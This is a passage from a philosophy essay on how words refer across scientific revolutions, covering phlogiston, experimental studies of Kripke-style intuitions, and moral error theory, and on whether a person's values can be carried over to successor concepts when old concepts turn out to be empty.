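This may be unfair to functionalists, but someone rescuing a value can cheat by cutting down a description until something fits it, as the landlord did with his sweaters. For example, they could reduce "the spirit in the metal" to the metal's shine, but that would be little comfort to an alchemist who longed to commune with the spirit.

### Words that outlive their theories

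The two theories of reference also differ on what happens when one scientific theory replaces another. Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), argued that a sweeping new theory replaces the whole ontology of the old one. Scientists may keep some of the old words, but the words change meaning, even some that report observations. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, held a similar view.

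Mallon and colleagues reconstruct Kuhn and Feyerabend's reasoning as follows. Terms such as "mass" get their definitions from their roles in a theory. A revolution like Einstein's changes those roles, so it also changes what the terms refer to. Later scientists are therefore not learning more about the things their predecessors studied, so there is no scientific progress. If Kuhn and Feyerabend are right, an agent that valued something under the old theory couldn't expect to learn more about that thing from the new one.

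Putnam and Richard Boyd, who both thought that scientists do learn more about the same things, replied with the causal theory. If a term refers to a thing because a causal chain leads back to it, and not because of what people believe about it, then the beliefs can change completely while the reference stays the same. Two physicists with incompatible theories of the electron can both be talking about electrons. According to Boyd, it is now fairly well accepted that anyone who thinks science progresses in this way needs a theory of reference with some causal element.

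Kitcher thinks that changes of reference are less alarming than either side supposed. He imagines a perverse scientist who systematically swaps some of his terms. The scientist's colleagues would be confused at first, but with enough patience they could work out the swaps and translate him. Communication would fail only if one group could not specify, in its own language, what the other was referring to. The coin-collecting robot was in that position after the prankster's upgrade, since it couldn't specify in the language of particles what "coin" had referred to.

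Putnam also made a bolder claim, that the terms of a mature science typically refer, and that this helps explain why science works. Laudan's list of successful theories whose central terms referred to nothing, which includes caloric, was aimed at this claim. It has twelve entries:

- the crystalline spheres that carried the planets in ancient and medieval astronomy
- the theory that illness is an imbalance of bodily humors
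- the theory that static electricity consists of emanations called effluvia
- a geology that relied on Noah's flood
- phlogiston
- caloric
- the vibratory theory of heat
- vital forces in physiology
- the electromagnetic aether
- the optical aether
- circular inertia
- spontaneous generation

The most impressive entry is the optical aether, a medium that physicists thought filled space and carried light as air carries sound. Poisson, who doubted Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a round disk's shadow. He thought this was absurd, but the physicist François Arago looked and found the spot. James Clerk Maxwell thought the aether was better confirmed than any other unobserved thing in physics. By contrast, Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move was unsuccessful for some thirty years, even though its central terms referred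 to real things.

One could reply that only some of a successful theory's central terms need to refer. Laudan points out that this removes the reason for expecting later theories to preserve what the earlier terms referred to. The reply also does little to help an agent, which would still have to find out whether the word it cares about refers.

The list depends on a theory of reference too. Laudan uses Putnam's judgments that "electron" and "gene" refer, because something roughly fits what earlier scientists said about them, and that "aether" and "phlogiston" do not. But someone who took the causal theory further than Putnam did could say that physicists who talked about the aether were referring to the electromagnetic field, since that was what they were dealing with all along. This would remove many of Laudan's examples, but it would also remove most of the difference between being wrong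 about a thing and being wrong that it exists.

### Dephlogisticated air

Kitcher looked for a position between these extremes by studying how chemists used the vocabulary of phlogiston. These chemists thought that anything that burns is rich in phlogiston and releases it into the air. They believed that wood leaves ash because its phlogiston has gone, and that a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can absorb only so much.

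In the 1770s, Joseph Priestley heated a red powder that chemists called the calx of mercury and obtained mercury and a new gas. According to phlogiston theory, the powder had become a metal by taking phlogiston out of the air. This should have left the air with room for more phlogiston than usual, so things should have burned in it unusually well, and they did. Priestley called the gas dephlogisticated air. Chemists now say that the powder was mercury oxide and that heating it released oxygen.

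The chemist Georg Stahl defined phlogiston as the substance that burning things give off. There is no such substance, so on this definition "phlogiston" refers to nothing. "Dephlogisticated air" means air with the phlogiston removed, so it seems to refer to nothing either. But Priestley reported that mice did well in dephlogisticated air, and that when he breathed some himself, his chest felt light and easy for some time afterward. He had inhaled a real gas, so it would be odd to say that the term referred to nothing when he used it to describe that gas.

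Kitcher's solution is to ask what each use of the term refers to, rather than what the term refers to in general. He compares the term to the name of a millionairess, Eustacia Evergreen, who hires an impostor to lead her public life. A neighbor who promises to introduce a guest to the famous Eustacia Evergreen is referring to the millionairess, but when he mentions that Eustacia has invited everyone skiing, he is referring to the impostor. He doesn't know that he is using one name for two people, but we can usually tell which one he means from what led him to speak.

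In his later work, which Bishop and Stich describe, Kitcher explains the difference by the speaker's dominant intention at the time:

- If Priestley mainly intended to pick out whatever fits a description, such as "air without the substance that burning gives off", the term referred to nothing, because nothing fits.
- If he mainly intended to pick out the gas in front of him, which he and the mice were breathing, the term referred to oxygen.
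- If he mainly intended to use the term as other people did, or as he had used it before, its reference depended on what an earlier speaker had intended in one of the other two ways.

The same approach works for other parts of the vocabulary. For a time, Priestley and Richard Kirwan thought the gas they called inflammable air was pure phlogiston. When they recorded its properties under the name "phlogiston", they were referring to hydrogen. Chemists also ranked metals by how rich they were in phlogiston, and were thereby tracking how readily each combines with oxygen.

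Kitcher uses *reference potential* to mean the set of events that normally give a term its reference in a community. Stahl's definition was one such event for "dephlogisticated air", and Priestley's experiments added others. A term can gain new events and later lose the old ones, so that it gradually comes to refer to something quite different. This may have happened to "Madagascar", which once referred to part of the African mainland and now refers to the island.

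Someone rescuing a value should look at particular occasions on which they expressed it. Suppose a doctor in 1780 wanted dephlogisticated air for a patient who was struggling to breathe. If he had seen the gas revive a mouse and wanted more of it, he wanted oxygen, and he could go on wanting it after giving up the theory. If he thought phlogiston was a poison and wanted his patient's air to be free of it, ordinary air would already have met his wish, because phlogiston does not exist.

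Often, though, a person has both intentions at once. The doctor might have said that dephlogisticated air was good for his patient because it had lost its phlogiston, without ever considering which half of the sentence mattered more to him. Kitcher accepts that two accounts of what a speaker was referring to may sometimes explain their words equally well. Field would say that the term partially denotes more than one thing in some such cases, but Kitcher knew of no convincing example from the history of science that required this analysis.

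### What the first speaker named

The causal theory also has a problem at the start of the chain. Suppose someone points at an echidna, a spiny animal that lays eggs, and gives its kind a name. The animal is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, and the speaker is in causal contact with all of these kinds. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because the theory has to explain why the speaker named the animal as an echidna and not as a mammal.

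If a word refers to whatever prompted people to introduce it, it is also hard to see how any word could turn out to refer to nothing. The people who first called somebody a witch were responding to something real, and so were the chemists who first explained a fire by phlogiston. On this view, "phlogiston" might refer to oxygen or to flames, and the widow's word "ghost" might refer to the loose shutter.

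Many philosophers deal with both problems by adding a description when the thing is first named. If the speaker names "that species of animal", the word can't refer to mammals in general, and the naming fails if the description is false. Reinikainen explains that this brings back some of the troubles of the descriptive theory. Kripke thought that if cats turned out to be demons, people should say that cats are demons. But if the first speaker had named a species of animal, people would have to say that there are no cats. The speaker would also have needed words such as "animal" before naming any animals, yet children usually learn "dog" before "animal".

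Reinikainen's alternative omits the description, at least for kinds that people can see. Cats have whiskers, hunt, and look a certain way, and one underlying feature, roughly their genes and ancestry, explains nearly all of this. Being a mammal explains much less. The word "cat" therefore refers to whatever shares the feature that explains most of what the first speaker noticed. To name mammals or animals in general, a speaker would need to see several species. Reinikainen admits that this leaves part of the problem unsolved, such as why the speaker named cats and not brief temporal stages of cats.

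On this account, a word is empty if no such feature exists. The people called witches had nothing in common that explained what their neighbors had noticed about them, so "witch" refers to nothing. Suppose ornithologists name a new bird the Key sparrow, but the supposed birds turn out to be robots that a birdwatcher planted as a prank. The philosopher Amie Thomasson thinks there would then be no Key sparrows. Reinikainen thinks the ornithologists would have named the robots by accident, because the robots share a maker and a design. He doesn't know how much things must have in common for a word to refer to them, and he allows that people may simply decide to call a word empty because they want to stop using it.

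Reinikainen doesn't think a purely causal account will work for theoretical terms like "phlogiston", so he makes their reference depend on whether the description attached to them is true. This makes Lycan's defense of beliefs less secure than it looked, because Lycan regards "belief" as a theoretical term. If the description has to be true, Lycan needs everyday psychology to be at least partly right. If it doesn't, he still needs a single kind of state that explains most of what people attribute to beliefs. Neuroscientists might instead find a dozen unrelated mechanisms, and then "belief", like "witch", would fail to refer even on the causal theory.

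## Whether reference decides if the value survives

Someone who cares about honesty and has followed the dispute over beliefs might try to find out which theory of reference is right. On the descriptive theory there may never have been any lies, while on the causal theory there probably have been. But philosophers disagree about whether a theory of reference can show that anything exists, and about whether they could ever establish such a theory. Even if they established one and it showed that beliefs exist, the person would still have to explain why that is a reason to care about them.

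### From "refers" to "exists"

Churchland's case against beliefs and Lycan's case for them are *arguments from reference*, which draw a conclusion about what exists from a theory of how words refer. Their last step relies on the rarely stated principle that something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it.

Bishop and Stich accept the principle, and their objection depends on its being obvious. If a relation connected "pig" to some sheep, it couldn't be reference. So anyone who proposes that reference is a certain kind of causal chain has to show that the chains lead from "pig" to pigs, from "belief" to beliefs, and so on. Anyone who proposes that reference is a matter of fitting a description has to show that the descriptions fit those same things. The two proposals connect "belief" to different things, so at most one of them can satisfy the principle, and perhaps neither does.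 Bishop and Stich don't claim that this is impossible to show, but they know of nobody who has tried.

Someone who holds that the principle is all there is to know about reference can avoid the job, but their theory then can't support any argument about beliefs. They would have to find out whether there are beliefs before they could tell whether "belief" refers.

Cohnitz (2007), in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?*, replies that both theories satisfy the principle automatically, unless one interprets "refers" by one theory and "exists" by the other. On the descriptive theory, saying that beliefs exist and saying that "belief" refers both mean that something fits the description people attach to "belief". On the causal theory, both mean that something is at the other end of the causal chain.

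This seems right, but it makes the conclusion less informative. Bishop worried that anyone who says "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen must also say that dephlogisticated air exists, and will soon have to accept a "metaphysical zoo" that includes witches and phlogiston. Cohnitz replies that saying so is harmless, because on the causal reading it commits them only to oxygen. By the same reasoning, when Lycan says that beliefs exist, he is committed only to some inner state at the end of a causal chain. Someone who cares about honesty wants to know whether lying affects that state in anything like the way they thought it affected beliefs, and they can't learn this from the claim that beliefs exist.

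Stich had earlier gone further. He argued that words stand in many relations to things, and that it is a historical accident that people's intuitions favor one of these relations as reference. He concluded that it hardly matters whether "belief" refers, or whether beliefs exist. The philosophers John Searle and Christopher Gauker persuaded him that the argument had gone wrong, since it would also make it pointless to ask whether black holes exist. Cohnitz explains that the argument fails because, although history determines what the sentence "black holes exist" means, its truth depends on what is in space.

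The abandoned argument works better for values. If English speakers had happened to adopt a different reference relation, the sentence "there are no beliefs" might have been true, but every lie would still have misled the same people and hurt them as much.

### Gödel in New Jersey and Hong Kong

Philosophers usually choose between theories of reference by asking which one fits their intuitions about cases such as Kripke's Gödel story. Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stich suspected that other people's intuitions might differ. Psychologists had found that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity and Westerners by causes, so the four predicted that Americans would be more likely than Chinese people to agree with Kripke.

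In 2004 they tested this on 31 undergraduates at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese undergraduates at the University of Hong Kong, where the teaching is in English. Each student read four stories, two of them modeled on Kripke's. In one, John knows nothing about Gödel except his supposed discovery. The students had to say whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the man who really made the discovery or the man who got hold of the manuscript.

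The other two stories were modeled on the prophet Jonah. Nobody fits what people believe about Jonah, such as that he was swallowed by a whale, but the legend may have grown up around a real man. On the causal theory, people who use the name may be talking about that man.

The experimenters gave one point for each answer that agreed with the causal theory, so a student could score from 0 to 2 on each pair of stories. Cohnitz reports the averages:

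| | Rutgers | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel stories | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Jonah stories | 1.23 | 1.32 |

On the Gödel stories, the Americans gave Kripke's answer about 57 percent of the time and the Hong Kong students about 32 percent, a statistically significant difference. On the Jonah stories, the Hong Kong students gave Kripke's answer slightly more often, but the difference was not significant.

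Students from the same university also disagreed with one another. Mallon and colleagues report that as many as 45 percent of the Americans gave the descriptive answer to one story, and that over 30 percent of the Chinese students sometimes gave the causal one. Stich had found even less agreement in an earlier survey about scientific terms. He asked, for example, whether Democritus and modern scientists were referring to the same things when they talked about atoms. After about a hundred responses, he could find no pattern and gave up.

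Critics of the 2004 experiment pointed out that "talking about" could mean either the person John has in mind or the person the name stands for. Students might also have answered from John's point of view, in which Gödel is the discoverer. Experimenters rewrote the stories to address these objections and got broadly similar results. Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2013), in *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?*, mention a then-unpublished replication in which Japanese participants also tended to give descriptive answers. Van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues (2020), in *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names*, carried out the first systematic meta-analysis of the replications. The debate was still continuing when D'Agruma (2024), in *Social facts, circularity and causal-historical connections in experimental semantics*, criticized one of the more recent contributions.

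Mallon and colleagues argue that if intuitions about reference vary, arguments from reference fail however philosophers respond. If philosophers stop looking for a theory of reference, the arguments lose their first premise. If they choose a theory for reasons other than intuitions, for example because it allows beliefs to exist, they can't then use it to show that beliefs exist.

Or they could say that words refer differently for people with different intuitions. Then one philosopher could truly say "beliefs exist" while a colleague truly says "beliefs don't exist", just as someone in New York can truly say "it's noon" to a friend in Paris who truly says "it isn't". The philosophers wouldn't be disagreeing, but they couldn't know that, because people don't know which group they belong to. For example, almost every philosopher accepted the descriptive theory until Kripke presented his cases,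 when many discovered that they had intuitions against it. A complete theory of reference also has to settle many smaller questions, such as what the first speaker named, and people's intuitions may differ on each.

Letting reference decide what to value would then have a strange consequence. Two sisters might hate being lied to for the same reasons, agree about every fact of neuroscience, and differ only in their intuitions about how words like "belief" refer. If the same people deceived them both, one sister would have to conclude that nobody had ever lied to her, and the other that plenty of people had. It is hard to see why the first sister should mind the deception any less.

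### Replies on behalf of reference

Cohnitz objects that the experiment tested proper names, whereas arguments from reference concern general terms like "belief". He also thinks the Jonah stories are the relevant ones, because Churchland and Lycan disagree about whether a word can refer when nothing fits its description, as happens in those stories. The two groups of students hardly differed on them.

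This is a fair reply to the claim about cultures, but the Jonah averages still imply that more than a third of the answers in each group went against the causal theory. Machery and colleagues add that, in their own early data, intuitions about kinds of thing vary even more than intuitions about names.

Cohnitz suggests, more practically, that people who mean different things by a sentence can simply say what they mean. Churchland could say that nothing fits the laws of everyday psychology, and Lycan could say that some inner state lies at the end of the chain. Both statements may be true, but someone who cared about honesty would still need to work out whether either one affects what is wrong with lying.

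Another defense of these arguments relies on what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called *explication*, replacing a loose everyday concept with a more precise one, rather than trying to discover how people already use the word. In 2006, for example, the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared its orbit of debris. Of the nine familiar planets, only Pluto didn't meet the definition. A survey of people's intuitions couldn't have refuted the astronomers, because they weren't describing how people used the word.

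Carnap thought a good explication should be reasonably similar to the old concept, precise, useful for stating general laws and, if possible, simple. Churchland could define beliefs, for the purposes of psychology, as whatever obeys the laws of everyday psychology, and then argue that nothing does. He wouldn't need to show that the descriptive theory is true of the ordinary word, only that psychologists do better with his definition than with its rivals.

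The defense protects the argument by making its conclusion depend on a definition that someone chose because it was useful to scientists. A girl who loved Pluto had no reason to stop in 2006, when astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded it, since Pluto was as small, cold and far away as ever. If she had loved it partly for being a planet, she could ask whether she had ever cared about the debris in its orbit. The astronomers chose their definition to classify objects in space and had no reason to consider what she loved.

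The philosopher Michael Devitt thinks experiments should examine how people use words instead of asking for their opinions about reference. A person can use a name well and still be bad at answering questions about it. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, therefore used "elicited production", a method that has participants use a name themselves. They report that the results count decisively against the classical descriptive theories of names.

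Devitt has also argued that if philosophers rely on intuitions, they should trust those of experts. Machery and colleagues reply that experts disagree too. Linguists who study the history or social use of language are more likely than philosophers of language to give the descriptive answer about Gödel, perhaps because the philosophers have read Kripke.

Tests of usage seem to be better evidence than either kind of opinion. But evidence about names may not carry over to "belief", and even a decisive result against the descriptive theory wouldn't give us a causal theory detailed enough for us to work out what "belief" refers to. Machery and colleagues made the second point about Devitt's earlier arguments, and it applies equally to the newer ones.

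### Two senses of "water"

People's answers may vary because both theories are partly right. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016), in *Ambiguous Reference*, argue that a word for a natural kind sometimes refers causally and sometimes descriptively, depending on the conversation. The idea comes from Kitcher's work on terms like "dephlogisticated air".

Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, tested a similar idea with Putnam's Twin Earth. They recruited 600 people online and analyzed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Some read about a liquid that looks, tastes and behaves like water but has a different chemical makeup, and others read about similar cases involving gold or tigers. Participants could say that the liquid is water, that it isn't, or that it is water in one sense but not really water at all in another.

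Only 25 percent chose Putnam's answer, that the liquid isn't water. 54 percent chose the answer that it is water in one sense but not in another, and this kind of answer was also the most popular for gold (68 percent) and tigers (42 percent). When the liquid didn't look like water, 81 percent said it simply wasn't water. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7. On average they agreed slightly with both, at 4.7 and 4.4.

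*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports a later experiment with contrary results. It used three sets of questions to test whether 600 participants counted newly discovered samples as members of a familiar kind when the samples matched it on the surface but differed in deep structure. The results didn't confirm the ambiguity view's predictions, but were consistent with the view that only underlying nature determines membership.

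One possible explanation is that "there's a sense in which" is easy to agree with. Most people would probably agree that there is a sense in which a wooden decoy is a duck, without thinking that "duck" has two meanings. But this can't be all of it, since only 15 percent chose the mixed answer for the liquid that didn't look like water. It is still unsettled how many senses "water" has.

People's wants can divide in this way whether or not the word "water" has more than one sense. A thirsty traveler on Twin Earth wants a drink, so the local liquid will do. A chemist there who needs H₂O for an experiment can't use it.

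### Witches and storks

Suppose the story about Schmidt turned out to be true. A committee that wanted to honor whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic should give its medal to Schmidt, and Gödel's wife could go on loving Gödel. Neither of them needs to know whom John is talking about when he says "Gödel". Students who gave opposite answers to that question in the experiment could still agree about who should get the medal.

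The word "witch" is a clearer example of a word that can refer to something without giving anyone a reason to keep the old attitude toward it. Cohnitz thinks that on the standard causal theory the word refers to nothing, because the people called witches don't form a natural kind. But on a looser causal theory, there were witches, because the word refers to the people its use traces back to, including the real women whom villagers accused.

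A farmer in 1650 who feared witches thought they could kill his cattle with a curse. The women he called witches existed but couldn't do this, so he had no reason to fear them. He might have reasoned that he had always feared witches, that "witch" referred to the old woman next door, and that he should therefore keep fearing her. Even if he was right about what "witch" referred to, his conclusion would be foolish, and dangerous for her. If his cattle were dying, he should have worried about disease, which "witch" had never referred to.

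The same problem could arise for "good". Mallon and colleagues discuss the philosophers Boyd and Robert Adams, who extended the causal theory to moral words. On this approach, people could discover what goodness is much as chemists discovered what water is. Boyd expects the discovery to be welcome, since he thinks people's use of "good" traces back largely to things that satisfy important human needs. But suppose historians found that this use traced back to whatever had kept rulers in power. A nurse who had spent her life trying to do good would have no reason to start propping up dictators. She could reasonably say that if this is what "good" refers to, it was never what she was trying to do.

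One could avoid these results by returning to the descriptive theory, on which "witch" refers to nothing because nobody fits the description. But a value can also survive when its word refers to nothing. Suppose a girl's parents tell her that a stork brought her baby brother, and she is grateful to it. There is no such stork. When she learns where babies come from, she can be grateful to her mother, who carried the baby for nine months, without pretending that her mother was the stork all along.

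So whether the old word refers and whether a proposed successor deserves the old feeling are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers are possible:

| | The candidate deserves the old feeling | The candidate doesn't deserve it |
|---|---|---|
| **The old word refers to the candidate** | Molecular motion, for someone who loves warm rooms and calls what they love "heat" | The accused women, for the farmer who fears witches |
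| **The old word refers to nothing** | The mother, for the girl who is grateful to the stork | Electric charge, for the man who loves warm rooms and calls what he loves "caloric" |

The top row assumes the looser causal theory. On a stricter theory, the farmer's case moves to the bottom row but stays in the same column. Changing the theory of reference can move a case between rows, but the right column depends on what the candidate is like and why the person had the feeling.

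### Reference as evidence

Reference can still help an agent look for a successor. If a word's use traces back to a certain thing, people have usually encountered that thing, and those encounters may have produced the feeling. For example, the doctor who had seen Priestley's gas revive a mouse should consider oxygen first when he gives up phlogiston.

Contact is good evidence only when the thing itself, not a story about it, produced the feeling. A child who fears the stove because it once burned her can keep that fear whichever theory of heat she accepts. The farmer had met the woman next door many times, but his fear came from what people said about witches. If he had considered only what he had seen her do, he might have found nothing to fear.

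A good fit with the old description is evidence of another kind, because people often value a thing for what they believe about it. When a candidate lies at the end of the causal chain and fits most of what people believed, as molecular motion does for everyday heat, an agent can usually move the value to it without much more thought. When the two theories disagree, as they may over free will, the agent should ask whether it cared about the thing it had been dealing with or about what it believed that thing to be.

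The answer may depend on the feeling. A daughter who learns that her father took his war stories from another soldier's life will probably go on loving him, since she came to love him by living with him. She has no reason to transfer that love to the soldier. But if she admired her father for his courage under fire, the soldier deserves that admiration more than he does.

Reference matters more directly when people have committed themselves in words. A jeweler who has promised a customer a gold ring has to know what "gold" refers to, because a ring of some other metal would break the promise even if it looked the same. If the customer is just as happy with the other metal, she can release him from the promise.

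## Recognising that no adequate successor exists

Some candidate successor will always be the closest match, even if none is adequate. In the Arbital essay, Yudkowsky advises mapping an emotion onto the real world "as best we can", and he suggests that good reductionists should explain how a thing exists if it has any scrap of reality. The widow's ghost has a scrap of reality, since the noises she heard were real and came from a loose shutter. Without a minimum standard for how well a successor must fit, following this advice would mean transferring her love for her husband to the shutter.

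One could require a candidate successor to fit some minimum share of the old description, to have an essential feature of the old thing, or to do what people valued the old thing for. The table lists three discredited concepts on which to test these requirements. Many physiologists once thought that living bodies had a vital force that dead matter lacked.

| Old concept | Nearest candidate | True of the candidate | Not true of it |
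|---|---|---|---|
| The widow's ghost | A loose shutter | It makes noises at night, it is louder in winter, it is upstairs | It is her husband, it knows she is there |
| Vital force | The chemistry of living cells | It is in every living body, it makes bodies grow, it heals wounds, it stops soon after death | It is something beyond chemistry |
| The immortal soul | A working brain | It thinks, it feels, it makes choices, it gives people their characters | It survives death |

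### A minimum share of the description

Lewis's standard for mental states requires only that most of the accepted statements be true. Three of the five statements about the ghost are true of the shutter, so by this standard the shutter is the ghost. If every statement counts equally, a standard strict enough to reject the shutter would also reject molecular motion as the successor to warmth, because motion also fit only three of the five statements in the earlier table.

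The brain does even better, with four out of five. But for a mother who cares about souls mainly because she hopes to see her dead son again, the brain lacks the one that matters, just as the jeweler's copy of the wedding ring lacked what mattered about the original.

### A commitment that nobody can give up

Lutz (2013), in *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, uses the example of God. If we discovered an all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly good creator who had never given Moses the Ten Commandments, we would say that God exists but didn't do that. If the creator turned out not to be perfectly good, Lutz thinks we would have to say it wasn't God. Perfect goodness is therefore a non-negotiable part of the concept in Joyce's sense, unlike the story about Moses.

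Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, gives the example of *tapu*, a Polynesian idea of the forbidden from which English gets "taboo". Tapu involves a kind of pollution that can reside in objects, spreads to people by contact, and comes off with ritual washing. Germs also live on objects, spread by contact and wash off, so a fair number of the statements made about tapu would be true of them. But Joyce thinks the pollution's supernatural side is central to the idea. A European explorer who didn't believe in it should have concluded that nothing was tapu, even if he could see that the idea was useful to the islanders.

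This limit can overlap with requiring a minimum share of the features. Joyce points out that requiring any two of three features is the same as requiring all three and accepting a near fit. The two limits differ when one missing feature is enough to disqualify a candidate.

The shutter fails, as it should, because a ghost has to be the spirit of a dead person. The chemistry of cells also fails if vital force had to be something beyond chemistry. But a doctor who tried to strengthen his patients' vital force wanted their wounds to close and their appetites to return. The chemistry of cells makes these things happen, so it is an excellent successor for him even if biologists are right that vital force doesn't exist.

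The limit can be too lenient when applied to the soul. The Greek philosopher Epicurus taught that the soul consists of atoms that scatter at death, and translators still call it a soul. This suggests that the word doesn't require immortality, so a brain might qualify. That doesn't help the mother. Specifying an "immortal soul" rules out the brain, but she has lost the same hope whichever phrase she uses.

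### Whether the candidate does the work

In Lutz's story, Steve and Rhonda are on a scavenger hunt for figures with four equal sides. Rhonda can't remember what a rhombus is and tends to think that rhombuses are squares. When Steve finds a rhombus, he tells her, "There's a square." The figure isn't a square, but it counts because they only need four equal sides. If they had needed a lid for a square box, it would have been useless.

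As with warmth, a practical test of this kind can have different results for people who valued the same thing. The doctor has a successor to vital force, but a poet who loved it for setting living things apart from machines does not. The mother has no successor to the soul, though a prison chaplain who cared about souls because they gave every prisoner an inner life can still care about that inner life, whatever produces it. The widow wanted her husband's company, which the shutter can't give her.

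The test also allows for degrees. Friends who remember her husband can give the widow a little of what she wanted from his visits, and she can value that without pretending that they are him. Some hopes can't be partly met in this way. A parent who hopes to be reunited with a dead son gets no part of that reunion from a photograph album.

This test seems the best of the three, since it is based on why people valued the thing. But people can cheat at it, as the landlord did with his sweaters. One precaution is to ask whether they already wanted the candidate for the same reason before they lost the old belief. The widow had always enjoyed talking about her husband with his friends, but she had never been interested in the shutter.

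### The happiness of ghosts

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth imagines someone who values the happiness of ghosts for its own sake. He asks what an AI trying to help this person should do if ghosts don't exist.

The problem arises because people mostly value things they infer rather than sense directly. Wentworth calls these inferred things *latent variables*. For example, a man can want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily somewhere, even if he will never find out. Some latent variables correspond to patterns in the world. Trees are one example, since you can learn something about other trees by examining one, and an alien with a very different model of the world could notice this too. Other latent variables, such as ghosts and perpetual motion machines, probably correspond to nothing. An AI that plans with a more accurate model than the person's may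 find nothing for the person's value to apply to.

A simple reply is that the person can go on wishing ghosts well if there are any. They can do this while being nearly certain that there are none, just as you can hope any people on a distant planet are happy. The wish needn't make them act foolishly. Suppose the person loses 1 unit of whatever they care about by lighting incense, and would value its effect on a ghost at 100. They should light it only if they think the chance of helping a ghost is more than 1 percent.

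This works because the wish is for the ghosts' sake. If there are no ghosts, none of them is unhappy, and nothing has gone wrong. But the widow wants her husband to visit her, and he never will if there are no ghosts.

The reply is also too quick if many other values depend on the ghosts. A family might tell the truth, work hard and look after their old people because they think their ancestors' ghosts would otherwise grieve. They can keep wishing the ghosts well, but that doesn't settle whether to go on telling the truth. They have to work out which of these things they care about anyway, and they may not trust their first reaction.

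### Morality without authority

Some philosophers think that everyone with moral beliefs is in a position like this family's. The best-known argument for this comes from J. L. Mackie's *Ethics* (1977). Joyce divides it into two steps, one about what moral words mean and one about what the world contains.

Mackie thinks that "good" always means, roughly, meeting the requirements in question. A good car meets the requirements of drivers, and a good chess move meets those of a player who wants to win. In these cases the requirements come from somebody. But when people call an act morally good, Mackie thinks they mean that it meets requirements that exist without anyone having made them. He argues that no such requirements exist, and concludes that nothing is morally good or wrong. This is an *error theory*, a view on which people sincerely make claims of a certain kind but the claims aren't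 true.

Prinzing, in *Metaethical Revisionism*, explains how moral requirements differ from other reasons and rules. Cookies in the kitchen give you a reason to go there only if you want one. The rules of etiquette apply to you whether or not you care about them, but you can sensibly ignore them. In Joyce's example, kidnappers have forced Celadus to fight as a gladiator, and he should obviously break the rules and throw sand in his opponent's eyes, because he can't save himself any other way. Most people think they can't set morality aside so easily, and that a murderer has a reason not to kill no matter what he wants.

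Joyce thinks this authority is a non-negotiable part of morality. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Myth of Morality*, he holds that we wouldn't understand someone's claims as moral ones without it. He also argues that all reasons for action depend on the agent's interests and desires, so nothing has the authority that morality needs.

Many philosophers reject one step or the other. Some think that moral talk never involved such strange requirements, and others think that the requirements exist and aren't strange. *How to Argue for the Error Theory* reports that Joyce's 2024 book on the subject uses a collection of arguments and criticizes both Mackie and his earlier self for relying too heavily on one or two. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, is not persuaded by the new arguments. He objects, for example, that one of them assumes that the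 world contains only physical facts.

Prinzing grants both of Mackie's steps for the sake of argument and still denies that we must give up morality. People have changed their understanding of mass, atoms and marriage without concluding that none of these exist. Prinzing agrees that this isn't always possible. Someone who says that God exists but isn't the creator of the universe, or all-powerful, has changed the subject. In Prinzing's view, a concept survives a revision if it still serves the same function, and moral concepts could still serve theirs without the special authority.

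Lillehammer, in *Projection, Indeterminacy and Moral Skepticism*, similarly argues that some errors in moral thought are local. People sometimes insist that a moral question has one right answer when it has several. For example, the members of a club might argue bitterly over which of two voting systems is right, while a similar club next door does well with the other one. People can correct this mistake without giving up morality, and many answers will still be wrong. It may be fine to give someone with a headache either aspirin or paracetamol, but it would be wrong to give them all the pills in both bottles. Lillehammer doesn't try to treat authority in the same way, though, and an error theorist could reply that authority is much more central to morality.

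The way people use moral words may not settle whether authority is essential to morality. In *Metaethical pluralism*, Joyce himself suggests that moral skepticism and moral naturalism, which treats moral properties as part of the world that science describes, may both be permissible. Morality would then be like the straight lines in Papineau's example, which people could keep or discard depending on how they chose to use the phrase "straight line".

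The practical test gives a clearer answer, because morality has more than one use. If Mackie and Joyce are right, a successor can still guide people who already care about others, but it can't support the claim that everyone has a reason to avoid cruelty, whatever they want. A woman who hates cruelty can go on opposing it without an objective moral law. She can also restrain a contented torturer and try to make him care, but she can't truthfully tell him that he has a reason to stop regardless of what he wants.

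### What to do without a successor

The "now what" problem is the philosophical question of how to live after accepting an error theory. Answers to it are practical advice, so they depend on what the person wants. *The Goal Problem in the 'Now What' Problem* argues that this is a serious difficulty for anyone who claims to have one answer for everybody. Such a claim assumes that normal people all have the goals that make the advice sound, but the more exactly one specifies those goals, the less likely it is that they all do.

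The simplest option is to give the value up. This is easy for someone who only lit a little incense for ghosts, but much harder with morality. Lutz imagines Errol, an error theorist, whose friend Rachel sees a news report about a serial killer and says how awful it is. If Errol answers that nothing is really awful, he could lose a friend. He may also be unable to drop habits of thought he has had since childhood. If he does drop them, he will lose a restraint that kept him from doing things he would later regret.

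Some error theorists nevertheless want to abolish morality. In *Morality*, a review of Joyce's 2024 book, Morris (2025) points out that people have used moral arguments to promote wars and to obstruct gun control and vaccination. He also cites a study by Lazar Stankov and Jihyun Lee. Eight of the ten countries where people emphasized morality least had less favorable attitudes to violence than average, and seven of the ten where they emphasized it most had more favorable ones. This is weak evidence that morality causes violence, since people surrounded by violence may have more occasion to moralize. Morris doesn't claim to have settled the question, but he is right that Joyce can't assume morality does more good than harm.

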